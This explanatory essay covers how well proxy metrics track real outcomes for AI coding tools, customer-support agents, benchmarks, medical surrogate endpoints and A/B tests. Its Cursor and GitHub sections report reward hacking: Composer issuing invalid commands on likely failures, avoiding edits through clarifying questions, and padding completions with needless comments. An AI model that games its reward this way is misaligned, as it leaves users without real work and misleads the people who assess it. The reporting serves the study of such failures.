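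GitHub now also counts accepted-and-retained characters, meaning those that stay in the developer's code. In live tests, it also tracks how often completions appear and how quickly they arrive. Before those tests, it checks whether the suggested code builds and passes unit tests, has another AI model grade the suggestions, and asks its own developers to compare versions side by side. It reports that its latest model raised the acceptance rate by 12% and retained characters by 20%. Shorter suggestions, as in the example above, would have raised the acceptance rate but lowered the number of retained characters.

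Longer completions can also raise the number of retained characters without being more useful, because a needless comment adds to the count if the developer leaves it in place. An early version that GitHub trained with reinforcement learning produced overlong completions with too many comments, which the company calls reward hacking. GitHub responded by penalising unnecessary comments.

Devin's *The Golden Metrics*, from the maker of a competing tool, favours characters per opportunity. This measure accounts for how often a tool attempts a suggestion, so a tool cannot raise its score by withholding suggestions when it is unsure. The article claims that cutting corners cannot substantially raise the measure. GitHub's surplus comments suggest otherwise, at least if developers accept them, because the characters in comments count too.

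Staying silent is sometimes the right choice, however. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes a new model for Tab, the completion tool in the code editor Cursor. The model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and has a 28% higher acceptance rate. If these are relative changes on the same amount of traffic, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. Developers benefit because they have fewer bad suggestions to dismiss.

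The table applies those changes to an invented starting point of 1,000 suggestions and a 30% acceptance rate. It also includes an invented third model that withholds half of the old model's suggestions.

| | Old model | Cursor's changes | Withholding model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 1,000 | 790 | 500 |
| Accepted | 300 | 303 | 200 |
| Rejected | 700 | 487 | 300 |
| Acceptance rate | 30% | 38% | 40% |
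| Value at +0.75 per acceptance, −0.25 per rejection | 50 | 106 | 75 |
| Value at +0.9 per acceptance, −0.1 per rejection | 200 | 224 | 150 |

The withholding model has the highest acceptance rate, but whether it is better than the old model depends on how much a rejected suggestion costs the developer. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain illustrate their training method with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If a suggestion has a probability p of acceptance, the expected reward for showing it is

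0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model should show it only if p is above 25%. This reward makes one acceptance worth three rejections. The withholding model dropped 500 suggestions, of which developers would have accepted 100, or 20%, so at this price it beats the old model. If one acceptance is worth nine rejections, the threshold falls to 10% and the withholding model leaves developers worse off. Acceptance counts cannot reveal which price is right. For that, the team needs evidence of how much an unwanted suggestion slows people down. The reward that Cursor actually uses is more complicated and also takes account of a suggestion's size.

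The rate also depends on who uses the tool. A study that Cursor describes found that less experienced programmers accept Tab's suggestions more readily, while experienced ones more readily accept agents' work. If a company hires many junior developers, its acceptance rate for Tab may rise even if the tool hasn't changed.

For agents, Cursor measures what users do after accepting code. *Improving agent with semantic search* (Heule, Jia and Jain, 2025) reports an experiment in which one group of users had an agent that could search code by meaning and another had the same agent without that tool. With the tool, users kept 0.3% more of the agent's code, and 2.6% more in projects with at least 1,000 files. Without it, users sent 2.2% more dissatisfied follow-up requests. Both measures are closer to the outcome than acceptance is, but both count an abandoned project as a success if the user neither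 deletes the agent's code nor complains about it.

Selecting easy cases is harder to spot when the system itself decides what to attempt. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report two instances of this in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, which describes how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on the reactions of real users. At first, the team discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid tool command. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, so those failures never counted against it. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because the reward did not penalise code it had not written. It made fewer and fewer edits until the team changed the reward.

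Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with when real users are involved, and that raising the reward must improve the model if the reward captures what users want. The Goodhart test checks whether that condition holds. It did not hold in either of their cases, even though the users were real. They caught the second problem through monitoring. Counting how often the model edits anything is useful here because the count falls when the model starts avoiding work.

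### Resolution in customer support

Intercom sells Fin, an AI agent that answers customers' questions on behalf of other companies, and usually charges $0.99 for each "resolution". Sher explains in *Fin AI Agent outcomes* what counts as one. A resolution is confirmed when the customer indicates that the answer helped, for example by writing "Ok thanks", and assumed when the customer leaves after Fin's last answer without asking for more help.

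A customer who leaves may have solved the problem or given up. Sher acknowledges that a frustrated customer who leaves counts as an assumed resolution, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the conversation to a human. Intercom also counts some conversations as resolved even though the customer asked for a person. This happens when the company using Fin has set it to collect details before the handover and the customer stops replying at that point.

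Some of the rules limit false passes. Intercom doesn't count a reply to a greeting as a resolution, or a clarifying question that the customer never answers. If the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom removes the resolution from the bill, even in a later billing period. But a forum post, *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026), points out that this correction misses customers who email three days later or call instead.

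Even Intercom's staff have misstated what counts as a resolution. In the forum thread *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, they correct an earlier statement that a conversation would not count if a human colleague replied after Fin. It counts unless the customer asks for further help, so Fin can get credit for a problem that a human solved.

Intercom's *Fin AI Agent report* lists separate rates for confirmed and assumed resolutions, which makes it much easier to estimate how many problems Fin solved. Suppose that out of 1,000 conversations, 200 end in a confirmed resolution and 400 in an assumed one, where the customer left silently. If every confirmation is genuine, Fin solved the problem in at least 20% of conversations and at most 60%. To narrow that range, the company could contact a random 100 of the customers who left silently. If 60 of them no longer have the problem, the best estimate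 is 200 + 240 = 440 solved problems, or 44%. This is still a little high, because some people write "thanks" before trying the answer.

An outcome statement for this product could be: "Seven days after first contacting us, the customer no longer has the problem and has not had to raise it again through any channel." To check this, the company would have to match chats, emails and calls from the same person and contact a sample of people who stopped replying. This is far more work than reading the resolution rate from a dashboard, so the company might do it once a month and use the rate in between.

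### From coding activity to downloads

A gain at an early stage of software development can shrink or disappear before it reaches users. Suppose a company publishes software for other programmers to download. After it adopts an AI tool, its developers make twice as many code changes, but releases rise by only 25% and downloads stay flat. The number of changes per release is now 1.6 times what it was.

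Several things could explain the gap between activity and releases. Developers may split the same work into smaller pieces, which raises volume without adding anything. They may write more code that never ships. Or the AI may speed up writing code but not review and testing, so the extra code waits in a queue. These explanations call for different remedies, and a team could tell them apart by recording the size of each change, the share of changes that reach a release and how long each change spends in review.

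The flat downloads are harder to interpret. More releases may compete for the same users, or users may need time to discover them. Downloads are also a proxy, because someone who already has a program may benefit from a more reliable version without downloading it more often, while automated systems can fetch the same package many times a day. Flat downloads therefore suggest that the software isn't reaching many more people, but existing users may still have benefited.

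The same caution applies to the study Cursor describes, which found that companies merged 39% more pull requests (proposed code changes) after Cursor's agent became the default. A merged change has passed one more check than code on a developer's screen, but it is still several steps from benefiting users, so a company that saw the same result should not report it as a 39% increase in useful software.

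### Why more of the same data may not help

A team that does not know how much its users mind interruptions or later repairs may try to find out by recording more of their choices, but sometimes no amount of such data is enough. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) studies algorithms that infer a reward function from what people do or prefer. Often several reward functions fit the data equally well, and would still do so if the data were unlimited. The true reward function is then only partially identifiable, meaning the data narrow it down to a group of candidates but cannot single out one.

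Let f(R) be the data that people would produce if R were their reward function, and let g(R) be the decision that the team should then make. The data cannot distinguish R₁ from R₂ if f(R₁) = f(R₂). They are still sufficient for the decision if

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂),

because every candidate that fits the data then leads to the same decision. For example, nobody can tell from a record of which option people preferred whether each option is worth twice as much to them, but doubling every value does not change which version is best.

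In other cases the ambiguity does matter. Suppose the first three versions of a coding tool, A, B and C, complete single lines of code, and the fourth, D, writes whole functions. The table gives invented figures for the minutes of writing each version saves per task and the minutes of repair its code needs in the following month. The outcome could be either the writing time saved or that time minus the repair time.

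| Version | Writing time saved | Later repairs | Outcome 1: time saved | Outcome 2: time saved minus repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| B | 8 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| C | 12 | 2 | 12 | 10 |
| D | 30 | 40 | 30 | −10 |

Developers have always preferred C to B and B to A. Both outcomes predict all these choices, because the first three versions need the same amount of repair. But D is the best under the first outcome and the worst under the second. More choices among A, B and C, however many, would not help the team decide whether to release D.

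Asking developers to choose between C and D on the first day would not show whether they care about repairs either, because even a developer who does may pick D without expecting them. The team could instead let some developers use each version for a month, show them how long they spent on repairs, and ask which version they want to keep. Those who care only about writing time would keep D, and those who also care about repairs would keep C.

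Skalse and colleagues show that if people compare complete sequences of events, we can't learn anything from their choices about the reward for steps that no sequence can reach. Similarly, in the example, the tool could not lead to 40 minutes of repairs before anyone built D, so we couldn't learn from any choice how much developers would mind those repairs.

Changes in a product's environment cause a related problem. Suppose an action leads to result X half the time and result Y otherwise, and the data show only that its average reward is 5. X and Y might each be worth 5, or X might be worth 10 and Y 0. If the action always leads to Y after an update, its value is 5 in the first case and 0 in the second. The paper proves that for a broad class of data, including expert demonstrations, the inferred reward could take any value for actions whose consequences have changed. The proof assumes that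 rewards may depend on an action's result as well as on the action itself.

The form of the data matters as well as the amount. In a common model of human choice, the probability that a person picks option 2 over option 1 is

1 / (1 + e^(−β(G₂ − G₁))),

where G₁ and G₂ are the values of the options and a higher β means fewer mistakes. With β = 1, people choose the better option 73% of the time if it is better by 1 and 88% of the time if it is better by 2. The size of the majority therefore reveals how much better an option is, whereas a record of which option won reveals only the order. A team needs the size when it has to weigh a small gain for most users against a large loss for a few. But the inference works only if people's mistakes really follow this formula, and Skalse and colleagues note that such assumptions are unlikely to hold perfectly.

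They also prove that combining two sources of data reduces the ambiguity about the reward when each source reveals something the other doesn't. But most of the sources they study are ambiguous in similar ways as long as the environment stays the same, so they suggest collecting data from several environments. For a product team, this is a reason to try versions that differ in the disputed qualities before logging another kind of click.

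### The objection that users have no single outcome

An outcome statement assumes there is something for the proxy to represent. A critic could reply that users want many things, that these things have no common scale, and that any short statement of the outcome is just another simplified metric. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term "value capture" for cases where simple metrics replace richer values. For example, someone who starts counting steps for their health may end up caring about the count instead.

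In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth agrees that something goes wrong in such cases but asks exactly when maximising a proxy makes things worse. The paper builds on a 2020 model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, in which a state of the world consists of n features, such as a coding tool's speed and how easy its code is to maintain. As in Wang and Huang's model, the features compete for limited resources, and the proxy leaves out some of the features. Each feature has a lowest possible level.

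In this model, fully maximising the proxy drives every feature the proxy omits to its lowest level. If an omitted feature were any higher, the process could lower it and shift the freed resources to a feature the proxy includes, raising the proxy further.

Maximising a proxy that omits part of the true value can raise or lower the true value, depending on the starting point. In Neth's example, the true value is x + y, the proxy is x alone, and resources limit the two features to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, with neither below zero. Maximising x leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, for a true value of about 4.25. Someone who started at x = y = 3, with a true value of 6, loses, but someone who started at x = y = 2, with a true value of 4, gains slightly.

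Neth therefore adds a condition called Actual Balance. It requires that some feature the proxy omits is currently above its lowest level, and that every achievable state with this feature at its lowest level is worse than the present one. Under this condition, maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than when they started.

The condition requires only an order of better and worse states, not a number for total value. Neth notes that the order can be incomplete, leaving some pairs of states unranked. Suppose some developers care most about speed and others about code that is easy to maintain. They do not have to agree on how many minutes a cleaner design is worth, as long as they would all rather keep today's tool than have any version, however fast, whose code nobody could maintain.

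This result answers the claim that proxies cannot fail people who have no single outcome. It describes where maximisation ends but not how soon the harm begins, and Neth acknowledges that a proxy may improve matters in the short run. Like Wang and Huang's model, it also ignores changes that improve several features together. In practice, a team may stop long before it reaches that end point.

The objection still applies when users disagree about which version is better. If a new version helps beginners and slows down experts, an average over all users would hide the conflict. The team can write a separate outcome for each group and ask whether the proxy could rise when no group gains, or when one group loses. The team should then decide openly whether to accept a loss for experts in return for a gain for beginners, since measurement can't settle that question.

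Neth also considers a practical remedy: pursue a proxy until things start getting worse, then stop and look for a better one. This requires only knowing whether things are getting better or worse, though even that can be hard to tell because harm may appear late or have other causes. An outcome statement can help with this without capturing everything users value, as long as the evidence for it would reveal a decline.

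Teams will need to revise their outcome statements as users notice losses that nobody thought to mention. Neth defends "moving the goalpost" in debates about AI benchmarks on similar grounds, as a way to update an imperfect proxy. But a team that rewrites its outcome after seeing the results can justify almost any release. Teams should date each statement, judge the current version of the system by the wording they chose beforehand, and apply new wording only from the next comparison.

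## Measuring how closely the proxy follows the outcome

Once a team has an outcome statement, it can record the score and the outcome for the same cases and compare them. The comparison can answer three questions, which people often confuse:

- Case by case: does an answer with a high score usually serve the user well?
- Across systems: do models with higher average scores serve users better?
- Across changes: when a team changes one system and its score rises, do users gain?

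A team needs the comparison across changes to know what to expect from raising the score. In the following invented example, a judging model grades a chatbot's answers from 0 to 100, and the outcome is the share of users' problems that the chatbot solves.

| Version | Average score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 60 | 50% |
| Medium model | 70 | 60% |
| Large model | 80 | 70% |
| Medium model, told to write longer answers | 78 | 60% |

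Between the small model and the large one, each 10-point increase in score comes with 10 more solved problems per hundred. On that pattern, the version with longer answers should solve 68%, but it still solves 60%. A larger model knows more, which improves both its answers and its scores, while the instruction to write longer answers raises only the scores. The case-by-case comparison may not reveal this either, because scores and solve rates both tend to fall as questions get harder, whichever version is running.

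A proxy can also be wrong about many individual cases and still be useful for judging whether a change improved the outcome. Suppose the judge marks each answer as good or bad and gets 30% wrong at random. If the share of good answers rises from 60% to 65%, the share marked good rises from 54% to 56%. With enough answers, the team would see the improvement.

For a pass/fail score, a short formula connects the two levels:

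pass rate = h × q + f × (1 − q),

where q is the share of good cases, h is the share of good cases that pass and f is the share of bad cases that pass. While h and f stay the same and h is larger than f, the pass rate rises exactly when q does. But a change that raises f also raises the pass rate, by turning more bad cases into false passes. A case-by-case comparison measures h and f for one version only. To find out whether a change has altered them, the team has to measure the outcome again afterwards.

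### Software tests and maintainers' decisions

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source software projects. An AI model writes a patch, a proposed change to the code, and the benchmark runs tests on it. Maintainers of the real projects consider more than test results when they decide which patches to merge. METR (2026) compared the two standards on 95 of the problems. It asked four active maintainers from three projects to review 296 patches from five AI models as they would any other contribution, without telling them whether a human or an AI had written each one.

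Maintainers' decisions vary, so METR also gave them 47 patches that humans had written and the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model whose patches were accepted as often as the human ones would score 100%. The models' test pass rate was on average 24.2 percentage points higher than their adjusted acceptance rate, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

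Together, the two gaps imply that the models passed the tests in about 58 of every 100 attempts and that maintainers would have merged about 23. If every maintainer's decision was right, the other 35 were false passes, so f in the formula above was about 45% (35 of the 77 attempts that maintainers would have rejected). Some of the 35 must be patches that another maintainer would have accepted, and dividing by 0.68 roughly corrects for this. With only 47 human patches, the true human acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between 16 and 30 points. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty, but the gap is large even at 16 points.

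Two further checks support the finding. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests, and when they reviewed 31 failing patches for 27 problems, they found a valid patch for only one problem. METR also asked how close each patch was to being fit to merge, and got a similar result when it counted patches more than 80% of the way there as mergeable. Objections to small details therefore do not fully explain the gap. Some rejected patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke other code or did not solve the problem.

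METR describes several limits of its study. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review, so the study does not show that AI models are unable to write acceptable code. Better prompts might fix many of the faults. The maintainers worked without their usual automated checks and may have recognised some of the human patches. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later ones may do better. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. A company therefore can't use METR's figure to correct its own test results, and would have to measure the gap with its own reviewers.

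If the tests exaggerated every model's success by the same amount, a team could still use them to choose between models. Whether the gap grows over time is less clear. On the adjusted scale, the acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test pass rate, but the standard error was 5.5, so the difference is not significant at the 5% level. When METR left out GPT-5, which was not the leading model on this benchmark at its release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn alone, the acceptance rate rose faster than the pass rate. METR calls the evidence for a growing gap weak, and five models are too few to establish a trend.

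Comparing successive models is more informative. Claude 4 Opus passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers would have merged hardly any more of its patches, because many of the newly passing patches were still badly written. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then passed about as often as Claude 4 Opus, and most of its improvement was in code quality. Anyone who looked only at the test results would have overrated the first upgrade and underrated the second. GPT-5 passed about as often as Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, but its code quality was substantially worse.

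These comparisons are still between models that differ in size, training data and much else. Even if test results matched acceptance perfectly across them, a team could not infer what would happen when it changes one thing, such as the prompt.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have studied for decades how closely changes in a proxy follow changes in the outcome. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement, such as blood pressure, that a clinical trial uses in place of the outcome that matters to patients, such as death. Researchers use surrogates because waiting for the true outcome makes trials long and expensive, and product teams use proxies for the same reason.

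Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition. A measurement is a surrogate only if a test of whether the treatments differ in their effect on it is also a valid test of whether they differ in their effect on the true outcome. To make this checkable, he set out three requirements:

1. Among patients with the same surrogate history, the risk of the outcome does not depend on which treatment they received.
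2. The surrogate carries some information about that risk.
3. The treatment's effects on the surrogate do not cancel out, leaving the average risk unchanged.

For a product, the first requirement says that

P(good outcome | score, version) = P(good outcome | score).

If two answers have the same score, their expected outcomes should not depend on which version of the system wrote them. A team can check this by grouping cases by score and comparing the outcomes of different versions within each group. The SWE-bench tests appear to fail this check. Maintainers would have merged about 40% of the passing patches from AI models and 68% of those from humans. METR warns against comparing humans and AI directly, because they worked under different conditions, but the differences in code quality between GPT-5 and its rivals also suggest that the tests fail the check.

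The first requirement is stricter than a team needs, because a score can fail it even if it rises only when the outcome does. The judge that misjudges 30% of answers at random is an example. When a new version raises the share of good answers from 60% to 65%, the share of good answers among those that pass rises from 78% to 81%. Knowing the version therefore still helps predict whether a passing answer is good, so the judge fails the requirement. A failed check is a reason to look for what the score leaves out before deciding whether to discard it.

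A proxy can also easily pass the check by accident. Medical studies often use a version of Prentice's criteria in which the treatment's effect on the outcome must become statistically insignificant once researchers adjust for the surrogate. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression* applies this version to multiple sclerosis. In a small study, almost any effect can become insignificant.

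### When the surrogate improves and patients die

After a heart attack, patients with frequent extra heartbeats have a higher risk of sudden death. Doctors hoped that drugs that suppress these beats would also prevent deaths, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), the researchers first gave patients one of three drugs and checked heart recordings to see whether it suppressed the extra beats. It did in 1,727 patients (75%), and the researchers then randomly assigned these patients to a drug or a placebo.

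Over an average follow-up of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients who took encainide or flecainide died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on the corresponding placebos (3.0%). The researchers stopped this part of the trial. Journal Watch (1991) reports that, in the final count, 63 of 755 patients on the two drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. More patients on the drugs than on placebo died from heart rhythm disturbances, which the drugs were supposed to prevent.

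In individual patients, extra heartbeats were a good warning sign. But the evidence for this came from patients whose hearts happened to beat regularly or irregularly, not from patients whose rhythm a drug had changed, so no amount of it could have shown what the drugs would do. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* gives this as its example of the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate and better surrogate values are associated with better outcomes, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse.

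*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) separates two kinds of evidence. Individual-level surrogacy means that patients who do well on the surrogate also tend to do well on the outcome. Trial-level surrogacy means that treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. To measure trial-level surrogacy, researchers treat each randomised comparison as one data point, made up of the treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the outcome. They calculate R², the share of the variation in the outcome effects that the surrogate effects account for.

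A proxy can predict outcomes for individual patients yet barely predict how much a treatment improves those outcomes. Some patients with breast cancer receive drugs before surgery. If a pathologist then finds no invasive cancer in the removed tissue, doctors call this a pathological complete response. In 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those with a complete response had less than half the risk of a relapse or similar event (a hazard ratio of 0.44). But across the trials, the R² between a drug's effect on complete responses and its effect on relapses or similar events was only 0.03, so knowing the first barely helped predict the second. In a different breast cancer setting, with 8 trials and 21,480 patients, disease-free survival predicted overall survival well both for individual patients and across trials, with a trial-level R² of 0.85. That proxy is useful because it gives results sooner.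 It takes about 6 years for a fifth of these patients to relapse or die, but about 13 years for a fifth of them to die.

Buyse and colleagues give three reasons why a surrogate can predict individual patients' outcomes but fail to predict a treatment's effect on those outcomes, and each reason has a counterpart in AI products.

- The treatment may affect the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate, such as a toxic side effect. A coding tool may write code that passes more tests and is harder to maintain.
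- Something else may drive both measurements. A patient with a mild cancer does well on the surrogate and the outcome, just as an easy question gets an answer that scores well and solves the problem.
- People may react to the surrogate. Doctors can give stronger treatment to patients without a complete response, which improves those patients' chances and hides the difference between the original drugs. A company that has staff rewrite every low-scoring answer before customers see it would find that the score no longer predicts customers' problems, even if the judge is excellent.

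### What past experiments reveal about a proxy

Companies with many users can collect the equivalent of trial-level evidence from A/B tests, in which they randomly assign users to the current version of a product or a changed one. Each test estimates how much one change affected the proxy and the outcome. After a few hundred tests, a company can see whether the changes that raised the proxy also tended to raise the outcome.

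The correlation between the estimated effects on the proxy and on the outcome is misleading, because both estimates come from the same people. If chance puts more of the enthusiastic users in the group with the new version, clicks and returning users will both look higher there, whatever the new version does. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023) gives a synthetic example in which the true effects have a correlation of 0.2 but the estimates have a correlation of 0.53. The estimates correlate more strongly because the noise has a correlation of 0.7 and twice the variance of the true effects. The paper also reports noise correlations of about 0.6 for many real metrics at Google.

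One remedy is to split the users in each experiment randomly in half, then estimate the effect on the proxy from one half and the effect on the outcome from the other. The halves contain different people, so their noise is independent and only the true effects can make the estimates vary together. Tripuraneni and colleagues instead fit a statistical model that separates the variation between experiments from the noise within each one.

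They then rate a proxy by how well its measured effect in a new experiment would correlate with the true effect on the outcome:

proxy quality = r / √(1 + N/V).

Here r is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and on the outcome, N is the variance of the noise in the measured proxy effect, and V is the variance of the true proxy effects across experiments. The top of the fraction is larger when the proxy is better aligned with the outcome. The bottom is also larger, which lowers the result, when the proxy's real movements are hard to detect. N shrinks as an experiment includes more users, so in larger experiments alignment matters more and ease of detection matters less. The best proxy therefore depends on the size of the experiment as well as on the product.

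The table gives results from 307 tests on a recommendation system. Agreement is the number of tests in which the proxy and the outcome both clearly moved in the same direction, minus the number in which they clearly moved in opposite directions, scaled to a maximum of 1.

| Proxy | Tests in which it moved clearly | Agreement with outcome | Proxy quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric 1 | 6% | 0.61 | 0.17 |
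| Metric 2 | 37% | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Metric 3 | 17% | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Weighted combination | 18% | 0.67 | 0.30 |

Metric 1 is rarely wrong when it moves, but it seldom does. Metric 2 moves often but is less reliable. The combination, whose weights depend on the size of each test, does better than any single metric. Still, a correlation of 0.30 is modest. If effects are normally distributed around zero, a proxy of this quality gives the right direction about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The 60% includes the many changes that made almost no difference to users, so the proxy is more reliable when an effect is large.

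Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2025), in *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, found the same tension between alignment and sensitivity, which is how often a metric moves detectably. Across 70 metrics and more than 300 experiments at Google, the most sensitive metrics tended to correlate least with the long-term outcome, daily active users. Daily active users measured early in the experiment had the best alignment and the worst sensitivity. The researchers searched for weighted combinations of metrics that could not gain sensitivity without losing alignment, or the reverse, and let people who knew the product choose among them.

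Zito and colleagues then followed the chosen proxy through more than 500 later experiments over six months. It was 8.5 times as sensitive as the early count of active users. When the long-term outcome moved significantly, the proxy had also moved significantly in 72% of cases, compared with about 40% for the early count. The proxy and the outcome never moved significantly in opposite directions in these experiments, although they report that this happens in fewer than 1% of cases elsewhere. This is good evidence that a proxy can keep tracking its outcome on new changes of a familiar kind. But "long-term" here means the last week of a 30-day experiment. The outcome is also a count of daily active users, and people can use a service daily without being glad of it, so the study doesn't show whether the proxy tracks what users care about.

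Smaller companies can use a simpler check. Jeunen, Pokharna and colleagues (2024), in *Powerful A/B-Testing Metrics and Where to Find Them*, describe how the video platform ShareChat sorted its past experiments by hand. Some had a clear and confirmed winner. Others involved large changes, such as a new model, but gave no clear result. To these the company added dummy experiments in which both groups got the same version. For every metric, it could then count three kinds of error:

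- false alarms, when the metric moved in a dummy experiment;
- misses, when the metric did not move although the change was large;
- sign errors, when the metric favoured the version that had lost.

Three metrics, including time spent on the platform, had no sign errors. By using them together, ShareChat could cut the number of users it needed by a factor of 3.5. But even if a metric had no sign errors in 30 past experiments, its true rate of sign errors could still be almost 10%.

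### Weighing the proxy against the outcome

Sometimes a company can measure the outcome during an experiment, but not precisely enough. A subscription service knows who cancelled, for example, but most changes affect cancellations so little that only an enormous experiment would show it. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, describes how Netflix handles this. A "north star" is the metric that a company treats as its measure of success, and so takes the place of the outcome here. Chou's method combines the two measured effects into one number,

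a × (effect on the proxy) + (1 − a) × (effect on the outcome),

and launches a change if this number is significantly above zero. The weight a is the one that produces the largest expected gain in the outcome over many experiments. When experiments are large enough, the two weights are approximately proportional to

[V + (1 + z²)N]⁻¹c.

V contains the variances and covariance of the true effects across experiments, and N contains the variances and covariance of the noise within an experiment. c contains the covariance of each true effect with the true effect on the outcome, and z sets how strong the evidence must be before a launch. The formula works like a regression that predicts the outcome effect from both measurements, with a penalty for noisy ones.

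Chou's simulations use the following values, with n users in each of the two groups.

| | Proxy variance | Outcome variance | Covariance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True effects | 1 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.8 |
| Noise | 50/n | 32/n | 16/n | 0.4 |

If no change had any effect, the measured effects would still correlate at 0.4. Noise can also make a good proxy look weak. With 1,000 users per group, true effects that correlate at 0.8 produce measured effects that correlate at only 0.46.

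The simulations use z = 1.645, a one-sided 5% significance test, so 1 + z² is about 3.706. With 1,000 users per group, the entry for the proxy's variance becomes 1 + 3.706 × 0.05 = 1.1853. Treating the other entries in the same way gives two equations, in which u is the weight on the proxy and v the weight on the outcome before scaling:

1.1853u + 0.1393v = 0.08

0.1393u + 0.1286v = 0.01

The solution is u ≈ 0.0669 and v ≈ 0.0053. After scaling them to add up to 1, the proxy gets a weight of about 0.93. With 20,000 users per group, the equations are

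1.0093u + 0.0830v = 0.08

0.0830u + 0.0159v = 0.01,

which gives u ≈ 0.048 and v ≈ 0.376, and so a weight of about 0.11 on the proxy.

The weight shifts because the outcome becomes easier to measure. A typical true effect on the outcome is 0.1 (the square root of 0.01). With 1,000 users per group, the noise in the measured outcome effect is typically 0.18, so its correlation with the true outcome effect is only 0.49, compared with 0.78 for the measured proxy effect. With 20,000 users per group, the noise in the outcome falls to 0.04 and its correlation rises to 0.93. The proxy's correlation barely changes, at 0.80, because more users make the proxy more precise but don't align it more closely with the outcome.

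Even in the larger experiment, with 20,000 users, the proxy has slightly more influence on the decision than the outcome does, although its weight is only 0.11. This is because a typical effect on the proxy is 1, ten times as large as a typical effect on the outcome. The proxy therefore typically contributes 0.11 × 1 = 0.11 to the combined number, and the outcome contributes 0.89 × 0.1 = 0.09. If the company first put both metrics on the same scale, by dividing each by the size of its typical effect, the proxy's weight would be 0.99 in the smaller experiment and 0.56 in the larger one.

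The next table uses the same values to show how often three rules would launch a change that has no effect on the outcome, and how often they would launch one with a typical gain of 0.1.

| Rule | No gain, 1,000 users | No gain, 20,000 users | Typical gain, 1,000 users | Typical gain, 20,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 5% | 5% | 14% | 80% |
| Proxy only | 28% | 45% | 75% | 88% |
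| Combined | 28% | 21% | 75% | 93% |

In small experiments, a company that looks only at the outcome misses most of its good ideas, which is the main argument for using a proxy. But a company that looks only at the proxy launches more useless changes as its experiments get larger, because a large experiment can detect small movements in the proxy, including ones unrelated to the outcome. Chou reports the same pattern whenever the proxy and the outcome are not perfectly aligned.

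With 20,000 users, the combined rule still launches about a fifth of the changes that have no effect. Chou's method maximises the total gain in the outcome, and launching these changes doesn't affect that total. A team that wants to avoid wasting work on them should require stronger evidence than the method does.

At Netflix, Chou applied the method to 15 A/B tests that compared 50 changed versions. The proxy was clicks, and the outcome was plays, which Netflix values more because they are more closely tied to long-term engagement. About 60% of the changes had a significant effect on clicks and about 25% on plays. For experiments with fewer than about 2 million users per group, the method put all the weight on clicks. That share fell to 52% at the typical size of 5 million and to about 10% at 25 million. The combined rule had the highest expected return at every size in the data, as expected,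 because the method picks the weights that maximise expected return in the same model used to compare the rules. A stronger test would fix the weights in advance and follow the outcome after new launches, much as Zito and colleagues followed their proxy for six months.

Chou also concludes that a company with a good proxy should run more, smaller experiments, because the expected gain per user falls as an experiment grows. But decisions in small experiments depend almost entirely on the proxy, so this advice is only as reliable as the evidence that the proxy is aligned with the outcome.

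### New kinds of change

All these methods assume that future changes will resemble past ones. Tripuraneni and colleagues formalize this by assuming that the true effects in every experiment come from the same distribution. They call this assumption strong and unsuitable for some applications, although they found no significant evidence against it in their own data. It is plausible for a recommendation system whose engineers adjust the same algorithm every week, but much less plausible when a team replaces its model, starts training against the score, or lets an agent act where the product used to give advice.

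Suppose a company using Chou's combined rule tests a change that raises the proxy by a typical amount, 1, and has no effect on the outcome. It would launch the change more than 99% of the time with 1,000 users per group, and 91% of the time with 20,000. If the change instead lowered the outcome by 0.1, the company would still launch it more than 99% of the time in the smaller experiment and 16% of the time in the larger one. The rule treats a large rise in the proxy as strong evidence that the outcome improved, because in the past the two usually went together. The rates in the previous table are lower because they cover the usual range of useless changes, most of which raise the proxy by less than 1 or lower it.

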